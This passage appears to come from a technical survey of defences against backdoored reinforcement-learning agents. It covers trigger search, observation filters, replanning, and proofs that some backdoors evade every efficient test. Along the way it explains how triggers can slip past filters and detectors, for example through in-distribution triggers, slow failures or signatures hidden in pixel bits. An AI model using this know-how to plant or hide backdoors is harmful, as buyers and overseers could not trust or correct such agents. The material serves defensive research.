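| Mobile network, responsive backdoor | 1.3 | 94.9 | 93.6 |
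| Mobile network, moderately responsive | 2.0 | 48.4 | 90.6 |
| Mobile network, rarely responsive | 1.5 | 12.1 | 73.5 |

For ants, training an opponent worked barely better than random movement, a comparison the original PolicyCleanse paper did not include. The humanoid result is a fairer test of guided search because random movement almost never worked with humanoids. The original paper's rate of about 80 per cent for humanoids came from 3,000 episodes, so the lower rate here does not contradict it.

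Chen and colleagues could not reproduce SHINE's published results, even after using its official code and emailing its first author several times. But Guo and Huang got SHINE to work reasonably well when they compared it with PolicyGuard. In the same tests, PolicyCleanse had an average AUC of 0.718 over single steps, although it was designed to evaluate whole policies.

On hard-coded backdoors, which switch to a separate failing policy, PolicyCleanse fell to 0.503, no better than guessing. Guo and Huang attribute this to the search having no learned backdoor to exploit. A learned backdoor usually responds to near-copies of its trigger, and the triggers that PolicyCleanse finds often look different from the attacker's. A hard-coded backdoor can use an if-statement that requires an exact match, so that near-copies have no effect and can't guide the search. SHINE remained effective, averaging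 0.826 for pixel patches and 0.810 for opponents' movements, probably because it starts from runs that already contain the trigger.

### Settings chosen with known backdoors

None of these methods trains on labelled policies, but labels still influenced some of their settings. The clearest example is N, the number of steps that PolicyCleanse's opponent plays, which Guo and colleagues chose partly by observing a held-out set of backdoored agents. For ants, N is 40 steps, the same length as the most effective trigger in the known attack. They justify the 50-step wait by showing that detection accuracy peaked there, and measuring accuracy also requires agents known to be backdoored. The reward cut-off for ants, however, is based entirely on the suspect's own runs.

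BIRD's threshold of −0.9 needs no labelled policies either, but the size of the performance drop it requires depends on η_max. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the real trigger cut the win rate from 52.8 to 16.5 per cent. If η_max were set to 100, the full range of win rates, φ would be only −0.36, and BIRD would miss the real trigger. A buyer has to choose η_max without seeing a triggered run. BIRD also recommends a more conservative threshold for agents that are not well trained, but a buyer would need examples of such agents to know how far to move it.

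In the Plan2Cleanse tests, an input counted as a trigger only if it reliably produced the intended malicious behaviour, which the researchers knew because they had planted it. A buyer could instead check for a general sign of failure, such as a fall or a lost connection, but would then be measuring something slightly different from the published rates.

A buyer can easily copy all these settings but cannot check whether 40 steps are still enough for a new game or an unfamiliar attack.

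### Weaknesses that nobody planted

The main objection to trigger search is that ordinary agents also have inputs that make them fail. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed this in simulated robot contests from the same family as those used to test PolicyCleanse. Opponents trained against one particular agent reliably beat it after less than 3 per cent as much training as it had received. The victims had no backdoors. Their opponents won by creating observations unlike those the victims had seen in training.

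*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that tricked an untampered Go network, playing without look-ahead, into passing too early and losing in 247 of 250 games. A search guided by reward would find this weakness, and a defender could easily mistake it for a backdoor.

Guo and colleagues reply that PolicyCleanse found no triggers in the clean agents, and that most of the triggers it found in backdoored agents were closer to the planted ones than to normal actions. But the clean agents did not closely match the backdoored ones. In three of the four games, the clean agents used networks without memory, while all the backdoored agents had recurrent networks trained by imitation. In sumo, even an untrained opponent could make the backdoored agents fall. Guo and colleagues suspect this happened because the agents had overfitted to normal opponents. The published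 tests again include no clean agent trained by imitation, and such an agent might fall just as easily.

The short playing time may also have protected the clean agents. A PolicyCleanse opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps and then stands still, while the opponents in *Adversarial Policies* can keep adapting throughout a game. Increasing N to catch longer triggers would probably also expose more natural weaknesses.

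BIRD offers a better answer in principle. It looks for inputs that the agent predicts will lead to good outcomes, then checks whether the outcomes are bad, rather than looking directly for inputs that make the agent fail. A clean agent should seldom be so wrong in its predictions, but the Go network was, and it passed in lost positions as a result. The Go paper suggests that this happened because these games differed greatly from those the network had trained on. BIRD's restriction to small, dense changes may exclude many errors of this kind, but its F1 scores suggest that it still flags some clean agents as backdoored.

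Chen and colleagues also ran the full Plan2Cleanse search on benign models in every environment and found no valid triggers. This is evidence that a search can avoid flagging benign models, although they used the same acceptance rules, which were based on known malicious behaviour.

Testing the input on other agents would not show whether the weakness was planted either. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) attributes natural weaknesses to self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. It notes that adversaries trained against AlphaGo-style programs won over 77 per cent of games against them but did poorly against ordinary human players. A natural weakness can thus be as specific to one agent as a planted one. A successful repair does not prove tampering, since natural weaknesses can also be repaired. In a later test, a simple rule against premature passing made the Go adversary lose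 all 1,600 games.

If an input reliably makes a robot fall, a buyer who only wants a safe agent may not care much whether the flaw was planted, because it is worth fixing either way, but the answer matters a great deal to a buyer who wants to reject the agent or accuse its supplier. The best evidence would be a comparison with several clean agents of the same design and training, but those are labelled examples, which the buyer may not have.

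### Normal rewards, longer triggers and slow failures

Some later attacks keep the rewards used to plant the backdoor within the normal range, which undermines BIRD's assumption that the trigger looks exceptionally valuable to the agent. In tests by Yu and colleagues, BIRD recovered 88 per cent of lost performance after ordinary attacks and 64 per cent after attacks of this kind.

A backdoor can also cause harm without lowering the reward that the defender measures. For example, a delivery robot that takes a slightly longer route past a particular building may lose only a few seconds. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse then have no drop in reward to follow, and SHINE has no failed runs to explain. Chen and colleagues suggest adding other unwanted outcomes to the reward, such as instability or broken safety rules. This helps with harms that the defender can name in advance, but the defender may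 not think to include a detour past a particular building.

When BIRD and SHINE reconstruct a trigger patch, they assume that a fixed pattern in one observation is enough to activate the backdoor. Triggers spread over several steps or several agents break this assumption. In Yu and colleagues' tests, BIRD's recovery was 74 per cent for sequences in single-agent games and 82 per cent in team games, while SHINE's was 88 and 84 per cent. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse can search for sequences, but only up to a length set by the defender.

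Finally, a triggered agent can fail too slowly for the search to detect. Guo and colleagues built one such agent for each of four games, and all four evaded PolicyCleanse, which relies on a clear drop in performance within its 50-step wait. But evading detection this way weakened the backdoor. The agents took 14 to 59 per cent longer to fail, and in three of the games the trigger made them lose only slightly more often than without it. Guo and colleagues conclude that attackers have little incentive to use this method, but leave open whether a better attack could avoid the trade-off.

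## Filtering observations instead of judging the policy

A defender can also run a suspect policy behind a filter that changes each observation before the policy receives it, without deciding whether the policy has a backdoor. If the filter removes the trigger, the backdoor stays inactive. Building the filter requires clean observations but no labelled policies, because the filter treats clean and backdoored policies alike.

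Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed such a filter in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* for buyers who cannot afford to train their own policy. Their example is someone who downloads a driving policy and tests the car for a few days at an enclosed site, where an attacker cannot show it a trigger.

### Projecting onto the directions of normal variation

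The filter relies on normal observations varying a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The defender builds it as follows:

1. Run the suspect policy through n trigger-free episodes and take one observation, a list of D numbers, from each.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these observations, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors u₁ to u_D, which are directions at right angles to each other, and their eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_D, which measure how much the observations vary in each direction.
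4. Keep the d directions with the largest eigenvalues.
5. From then on, replace each observation s with its projection, P(s) = (u₁ · s)u₁ + … + (u_d · s)u_d, and give that to the policy.

Suppose an observation has only two numbers. In clean runs, the first is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and the second is always 0. The eigenvectors are (1, 0), with an eigenvalue of 2, and (0, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0. The defender keeps only the first, so the filter turns any observation (x, y) into (x, 0). If the agent is at (0, 0) and the attacker adds a trigger of (0, 3), the filter changes the resulting observation from (0, 3) back to (0, 0) before the agent sees it.

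Bharti and colleagues use a similar layout to show how one trigger can do lasting damage. Their agent starts on the horizontal axis. Moving left earns nothing at first and then 1 at every later step, while moving right earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards. If each step's delay reduces a reward's value by 1 per cent (γ = 0.99), moving left is worth 99, compared with 1 for moving right. The backdoored policy moves left on the axis but right at a point above it. A single upward trigger at the start therefore reduces the agent's return by 98, even though its next reward is higher than usual.

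### The theorem

The theorem compares V*, the highest expected total reward possible without triggers, with V, the expected total for the filtered policy when an attacker can insert them. It makes three main assumptions:

- Clean observations stay within a fixed distance along the discarded directions, and extreme values are rare. A constant K describes how rare.
- Similar observations lead to similar action probabilities. A constant L limits how fast the probabilities can change as the observation changes.
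- The attacker adds triggers only along the discarded directions, and the average size of the observations the agent sees is at most B.

It also takes the backdoored policy to be optimal when no trigger is present. Then, with probability at least 1 − p,

V* − V ≤ [L / (1 − γ)²] √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε,

provided that the number of clean samples satisfies

n ≥ C d B² L² K⁴ λ₁² [D + log(2/p)] / [(λ_d − λ_{d+1})² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²],

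where C is a fixed constant and ε is the error that the defender will accept from having a limited sample.

The first term in the bound is the loss from discarding some normal variation, which occurs even without an attack. A trigger f that lies entirely in the discarded directions adds nothing to the bound, because P(f) = 0 and therefore P(s + f) = P(s) + P(f) = P(s). The remaining loss, ε, comes from error in the defender's estimate of which directions to keep. Halving ε takes four times as many samples, and a small gap between λ_d and λ_{d+1} also increases the number needed because it makes the kept and discarded directions hard to tell apart.

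In practice the bound is very loose. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so with γ at 0.99 the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The first term is 10,000 times the product of L and the square root of the discarded variance, so the bound is informative only if that product is below 0.01. Even with every other constant set to 1, an error of 10 would require about 32 million clean samples when each observation contains 32 numbers.

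### Boxing and Breakout

The filter needed far fewer samples than that in tests on two Atari games. In Boxing, the policy receives 32 numbers from the game's memory, eight from each of the last four steps. The trigger sets an unused number, which is otherwise always 0, to 255. The triggered agent walks up to its opponent and takes punches without fighting back. In Breakout, the policy receives four screens of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The trigger is a six-by-six square near the top left that makes the agent stop moving.

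In both games, the filtered agent did better under attack as the number of clean samples rose, until it performed as well as the unfiltered agent did when no triggers were present. The tests used up to 24 samples in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout. Each score is an average over only 20 episodes.

These sample sizes reflect how many directions the filter has to keep, about 24 in Boxing and 20,000 in Breakout. A filter built from n observations can keep at most n useful directions. In Boxing, extra samples help the agent see more of the game, but they don't help remove the trigger. The unused number is 0 in every sample, so a filter built from a single sample would already erase that number.

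Bharti and colleagues chose how many directions to keep by looking for a sharp drop in the eigenvalues, which a buyer can also find from clean data. Keeping too few directions hides parts of the game, and keeping too many can let the trigger through.

### A missing tile

Before building their activation detector, Vyas and colleagues repeated the Breakout test with a different trigger, a single tile missing from the wall the player has to knock down. They consider it in-distribution because it looks like part of the game, although the game's mechanics make that particular gap practically impossible. The filter still removed a white square in the corner, but it gave no protection against the missing tile, however many clean samples it used. Changing the number of directions, up to 28,000, made little difference.

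The third assumption, that triggers lie only in the discarded directions, failed. Tiles disappear throughout a normal game, so the pixels where they stand vary a great deal, and the filter keeps the directions that capture this variation. The theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to this trigger.

A filter of this kind also lets through combinations of normal changes that never occur together. Suppose the ball can reach a back tile only after breaking the one in front. If 1 means a tile is present and 0 means it is missing, with the front tile listed first, clean play produces (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both numbers vary, so the filter keeps both directions and passes (1, 0) unchanged, though it cannot happen in normal play. An attacker can use (1, 0) as a trigger without affecting the agent's normal behaviour.

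Vyas and colleagues also report that the filter took several days to run, longer than training the agent, but they do not break this time down. Finding the eigenvectors for observations of 28,224 numbers takes roughly 22 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics card should finish well within a day, so much of the time may have gone into collecting clean episodes and testing many settings. The method should be much faster for agents with short observations.

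### Triggers that partly pass through

A trigger can also lie partly in the kept directions and partly outside them. Suppose a car has two speedometers that normally agree. Normal readings lie on a diagonal line, and the filter moves any other pair of readings to the nearest point on it. If an attacker raises the second reading from 50 to 70, the filter turns (50, 70) into (60, 60), so the readings agree again but both are 10 too high.

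Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, use the ratio ‖f − P(f)‖ / ‖f‖ to measure how much of a trigger f lies outside the directions the filter keeps. For the speedometers, the ratio is 14.1/20, or 71 per cent. They applied the filter to agents that control mobile networks. Each observation has 160 numbers (eight measurements over 20 steps), and the filter keeps 20 directions.

They first confined the triggers from four attacks to the discarded directions, and the projection restored all of the lost reward, which follows almost directly from the algebra. They then let the same attacks alter the network measurements freely. The table shows how much of the lost reward the projection recovered in this second test, compared with an autoencoder (a network that compresses an observation and rebuilds it) trained only on normal data.

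| Attack | Share of trigger outside kept directions | Recovered by projection | Recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The projection was therefore nearly useless against three of the four attacks. An autoencoder can do better because it isn't limited to straight directions. In the two-tile example, it could learn that the back tile never disappears first. Uddin and colleagues did not test an autoencoder on Breakout, though.

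Their task is also too easy to show how much filtering harms performance. The agent has only two actions, and the harmless one is always correct. A filter that erased the whole observation could get a perfect score if the agent chose the harmless action when given a blank observation. This may be why eight clean samples were enough for full recovery, even though they cannot span the 20 directions the filter is supposed to keep.

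Uddin and colleagues add an alarm that sounds when the filter changes an observation by more than it changes 99 per cent of clean ones. The alarm had an AUC of at least 0.98 when the triggers were in the discarded directions. Its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.62 on the three attacks that defeated the projection, so the defender would get little warning when the filter fails. A classifier trained on both clean and triggered observations separated them perfectly, but a buyer has no triggered observations to train it on.

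### Predicting the next observation

A filter can instead compare each observation with a prediction of it. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Recover Triggered States*, train a network on clean runs to predict the next observation from the last observation and action. If the real observation differs from the prediction by more than a set amount, the agent acts on the prediction. Training took about 50,000 steps of clean experience in simulated control tasks. A trigger lasting one step cut the agents' performance to 58 per cent of normal, and the filter restored it fully. A trigger lasting two consecutive steps cut performance to 5 per cent, and the filter raised it to 95 per cent. Longer triggers should be harder to filter out, because each prediction then builds on the one before.

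This approach could in principle catch the missing tile, since a tile that vanishes without being hit contradicts the prediction. It would be less useful against a cross of lava that is really there, because once the cross is in view, an accurate prediction of the next observation includes it.

Filters for robots that follow written instructions have a similar limit. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) describes one that masks parts of the encoded camera image and rebuilds them from their surroundings. *TrustVLA* (2026) is designed to restore normal behaviour only when the trigger occupies a compact area of the image, and to fail safely when the trigger is inseparable from the objects in the task.

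### Replanning when a trigger appears

Projection deals only with triggers that someone adds to the observation, as Guo and Huang point out, and not with an opponent's movements. Plan2Cleanse, released in May 2026, covers both. Besides searching for triggers, it can protect an agent during a run by changing its actions:

1. Before deployment, search for input sequences that make the agent fail, and store the ones that work.
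2. During a run, check whether the opponent's latest move is close to a stored one.
3. If it is, simulate several hundred short continuations from the current position. One starts with the agent's own choice of action, and the others add random noise to it.
4. Take the action that leads to the highest simulated reward, then return control to the agent once the danger has passed.

Like the search, replanning needs only a simulator, a sign of failure and the ability to query the agent. However, the simulator must be able to start from the agent's current situation and accurately predict at least a few steps.

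In a running contest between humanoids, triggers left the backdoored agent with a win rate of 34.7 per cent. Retraining with PolicyCleanse raised this to 39.7 per cent, and replanning to 53.3 per cent. Replanning therefore beat even a benign agent, which won 47.0 per cent under the same conditions, so some of the gain probably comes from planning ahead, which could help any agent. Giving the benign agent the same planner would have shown how much. With four-legged robots, replanning did worse than PolicyCleanse, at 31.3 per cent against 40.3. Replanning took about 2,000 simulated steps for each humanoid decision. In the simpler mobile network, a decision took 26 milliseconds, and data rates under attack stayed above 11.5 gigabytes a second, close to the benign agent's 12.1.

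Chen and colleagues also compared it with the projection filter on Atari games with pixel-patch triggers:

| Agent | Pong, with triggers | Pong, no triggers | Breakout, with triggers | Breakout, no triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.033 | 1.000 | 16.25 | 22.93 |
| Projection filter | 0.973 | 0.973 | 21.46 | 21.46 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.950 | 1.000 | 20.50 | 22.93 |

Plan2Cleanse partly answers the missing-tile objection. It does not depend on a trigger lying outside normal variation, and it worked against triggers that were legal movements by an opponent. But it protects only against triggers that its search has found, and Chen and colleagues did not test the missing tile or any similar trigger in Atari. Their Atari search covers up one part of the screen at a time to find a single part that changes the agent's action when hidden. A missing tile is small enough for this to work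 in principle. However, the search examines frames from a poisoned game, about a tenth of which contained triggers in one test, so it would not find the trigger for a buyer whose frames never include it.

### Using an agent without a verdict

A filter changes every observation, so it can lower the agent's score even if the agent is clean. In the Atari comparison by Chen and colleagues, the projection filter lowered the normal score by 2.7 per cent in Pong and 6.4 per cent in Breakout, although Bharti and colleagues had found no lasting loss. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues built the filter from 12,000 clean steps, which can define at most 12,000 directions, while the original Breakout filter kept roughly 20,000. They also report identical scores and standard deviations for the filter with and without triggers, so the normal scores may not be separate measurements.

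If the Breakout scores are right, filtering lowers the score by 1.47 points in a normal game and raises it by 5.21 in a triggered one. On average score alone, it is worthwhile only if more than about 22 per cent of games are triggered. The owner of a self-driving car would accept filtering even if attacks were much rarer, because a single crash matters far more than slightly worse driving on every trip.

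The owner can measure how much the filter lowers the agent's performance by running the agent on a clean track with and without the filter. Measuring how well the filter protects against the backdoor requires the trigger, as does measuring a detector's miss rate.

A filter also gives the buyer no grounds to reject the agent, demand a refund or warn the supplier's other customers. Another defence would not always provide those grounds either, because there are proofs for some kinds of model that a defender can remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. The filter leaves the policy unchanged, so the backdoor works again if an engineer switches the filter off to recover the lost performance, or copies the policy into another product without the filter.

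Unlike a filter, a run-time detector leaves the agent's normal observations alone and alerts the operator when something is wrong. But a person or another system then has to take over, and the operator has to put up with false alarms. A detector may suit a factory robot that can stop safely. A filter makes more sense for a network controller that has to act many times a second with nobody watching, provided the filter can remove the kind of trigger used.

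## Backdoors that labelled examples would not reveal

For some backdoors, a defender could have an unlimited supply of labelled models and still do no better than guessing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such backdoors exist for several kinds of classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

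### No efficient test

A test here is any procedure that takes a model and returns 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". It is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a security parameter that works like the length of a cryptographic key. Write B for a model from the malicious training procedure and C for one from the honest procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

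Pr[A(B) = 1] − Pr[A(C) = 1]

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows. The first term is the test's detection rate and the second is its false alarm rate, so every efficient test flags clean models practically as often as backdoored ones.

The proofs differ in what the test can see, which models they cover and what they assume:

| What the test can see | Models covered | Assumption |
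|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers |
| All weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | It is hard to find a faint pattern in a few variables of noisy data (sparse PCA) |

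Someone who reads the weights may be able to see the outputs-only backdoor, but even they cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The 2022 proof still stands because it assumes that problems about arbitrary lattices are hard, and Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices.

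*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks and to defenders with unlimited computing power. It shows that the weights of clean and backdoored networks can have almost the same distribution. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.01, no classifier of the weights can exceed a balanced accuracy of 50.5 per cent, by the same formula that limits trajectory classifiers. The result requires a random, fixed first layer and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The backdoor is unusual in that it makes two very different inputs produce nearly the same output.

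Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 lattice result. Anyone without the key can efficiently find alterations that fool the model at least as well as the planted ones, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner little advantage over others.

### Why a labelled training set would not help

Suppose a defender tries to catch an undetectable backdoor with the most favourable labels possible:

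1. The defender knows both training procedures. Both are efficient, so the defender runs each 1,000 times and gets 2,000 correctly labelled models.
2. The defender trains any efficient classifier on these models.
3. The defender applies the classifier to the suspect model.

Together, these steps form an efficient procedure that takes a model and returns a verdict, so they are a test as defined above. The difference between the test's detection rate and its false alarm rate must therefore be negligible. A classifier with a balanced accuracy of 60 per cent would have a difference of 20 percentage points, which undetectability rules out. Two million models would not help either. Labelled models from a challenge such as TrojAI also would not help if the organisers made them by the same two procedures, because the defender could have made equivalent ones.

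The argument assumes that every backdoored model has a fresh key. If a supplier used one key for all its models, known examples from that supplier might contain information the defender could not have generated, so the definition alone does not show that those examples would be useless.

In the network of random cosine features, the trigger adds the same secret list of numbers to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the list by subtraction and then use the backdoor at will. With the outputs-only backdoor, seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

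### A game between attacker and defender

If a defender cannot judge a model in advance, it might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The players agree on a class of functions that answer 0 or 1, and then:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
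2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which. It can read the function's full description.

The trigger has to be random. An attacker who knew x* from the start could choose an f that already gave an unusual output there, then "insert" the backdoor by making that output normal. The defender would then have nothing unusual to detect.

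A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible combination. The defence needs no labelled models because it trains on the suspect function's own answers to random inputs. It learns a function from one batch of these answers, uses it to predict the answer to the input in question, and repeats this with fresh batches. It rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

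Suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A batch of 200,000 inputs then has at most a one-in-five chance of including a changed answer, so the defender learns the original behaviour from most batches. With enough batches, the defender wins about 98.5 per cent of the time. If the backdoor changes one answer in 1,000, the defender must limit batches to about 200 inputs, which is too few to learn from, so the guarantee no longer holds.

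The general version of this defence takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from random examples. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check how many yes-or-no tests an input goes through before reaching an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an endpoint 30 or more tests deep. A trigger usually has to reach a deep endpoint, because changing the output at a shallow one would affect too many other inputs.

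No efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, which covers practically any efficient computation. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a scrambled function, though a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. A malicious supplier, however, need not rely on ordinary training.

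### From single answers to whole runs

These results concern functions that answer one input at a time. Nobody appears to have published a version for reinforcement learning, but some of the reasoning carries over. The outputs-only backdoor activates when an input contains a valid digital signature, a string that only the key holder can produce. Even a long series of test runs in a simulator is an efficient series of queries, so it has a negligible chance of including such a string. The backdoored policy's trajectories in those runs would therefore match the original's.

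The attacker would need precise control over what the agent observes. One common type of signature is 512 bits long. On the 28,224-pixel Breakout input, an attacker could hide it in the last binary digit of 512 brightness values. The lava agent's 147 small integers can hold only about 500 bits in total, so the signature wouldn't fit. Encoding a signature in an arrangement of real objects seen through a noisy camera is even less promising.

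The cosine-feature result might also extend to policies, because it holds whichever method trains the output layer. An agent could keep the random features fixed and learn only its output layer from rewards. If no efficient test can tell backdoored starting weights from clean ones, then none can tell the finished policies apart after honest training. The trigger reverses the sign of every feature, so an agent that normally takes its highest-scoring action would take its lowest-scoring one. But most policies adjust all their layers during training, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive such training.

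The attacker-defender game is harder to apply to policies because a policy's actions affect what it observes next. Suppose a backdoored policy differs from the original on one in 10,000 of the observations the original receives. If these differences occur independently, about 2 per cent of 200-step runs contain at least one. After a difference, the agent may reach places the original never goes, and ε does not limit how the two policies differ there.

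The voting defence also needs independent samples, but states recur and successive observations overlap. A defender could take one observation from each run, but a batch of 200,000 would need 200,000 runs. The game's random trigger is also unrealistic, because an attacker who uses a cross of lava as the trigger has chosen that shape deliberately.

Related work on agents gives much weaker guarantees. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) bounds the difference in expected reward between a backdoored policy and the original, but this bound does not make their weights hard to tell apart. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), a method for watermarking agents that use software tools, uses the secret-key idea from the 2022 paper but requires a new protocol, because the constructions for classifiers do not directly apply to decisions made over many steps.

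### Why practical detectors still work

The impossibility proofs show only that some backdoors evade every efficient test. The TrojAI organisers planted their backdoors by ordinary poisoning and did not try to make the weights indistinguishable from clean ones, so weight classifiers could score an AUC of 0.99 without contradicting the proofs.

Run-time detectors look for a change in behaviour when the trigger appears. Guo and Huang used this approach to detect hard-coded backdoors, which leave no trace in normal behaviour. The impossibility result for circuits also covers run-time detection, but the original function in that result gives answers that look random, so a changed answer does not stand out. A useful agent is more predictable, so a detector could notice if an agent that normally walks around lava suddenly walked into it.

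Whether labelled examples can reveal a backdoor also depends on how the attacker plants it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who convey the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned data. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it too by repeating the training. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a rule that this defender would be unable to learn.

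Kaneko tested this on four language models that received lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions were 85 to 93 per cent accurate. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both were about 50 per cent accurate, even with 10,000 triggered examples.

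This should only partly reassure someone buying an agent. The defender in the proof already has labelled triggers, which a buyer lacks, and uses them to reconstruct the rule, not to find out whether a backdoor exists. A supplier who controls the whole training process can also avoid the restriction by tampering with the weights or the random numbers. The argument extends to language models trained on human preferences, but Kaneko does not consider agents that gather their own experience in an environment.

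### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor whether or not anyone could detect it, and compares them to washing hands without first checking for germs. The methods build on an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers to a random 15 per cent of questions. To find 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60 (77) and 25 − 60 (65, modulo 100). The user then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which questions the program gets wrong.

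The same approach works for a model when the correct answers follow a nearly linear rule. The defender draws a line through an input that an attacker may have chosen, queries the model at two random points on that line, and extrapolates from the two outputs to the original input. If the model outputs 7 at x = 3 and 11 at x = 5, the answer at x = 10 should be 21, regardless of the model's own output there. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own is distributed like an ordinary input, so a model that is accurate on average will usually be right at both.

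The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. Learning a linear rule from scratch, by comparison, takes more data as variables are added. But the method can multiply small errors by up to 20 times the number of variables. With 100 variables, an error of 0.001 in the model's usual answers could become an error of 2. The 2024 paper reduces this growth for tasks whose noise is not malicious, and gives related methods for polynomial rules and shallow decision trees.

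The defender has to rely on an assumption about the task, but doesn't have to trust the supplier. This puts the defender in a stronger position than smoothing does. Smoothing averages the model's answers over inputs close to a given input, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the answers on all of those inputs.

No published work appears to extend these correction methods to policies. The observation filter by Bharti and colleagues comes closest, while Plan2Cleanse, by Chen and colleagues, must find the trigger first.

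A pole-balancing agent might be a reasonable place to start, because for small tilts a good controller pushes with a force roughly proportional to the pole's angle and speed. The lava world would be much harder, since the right action can change completely when one square turns to lava. Even for the pole, the defender would need to know the distribution of observations, which depends on the corrected actions. An error in one action would also change every later observation.
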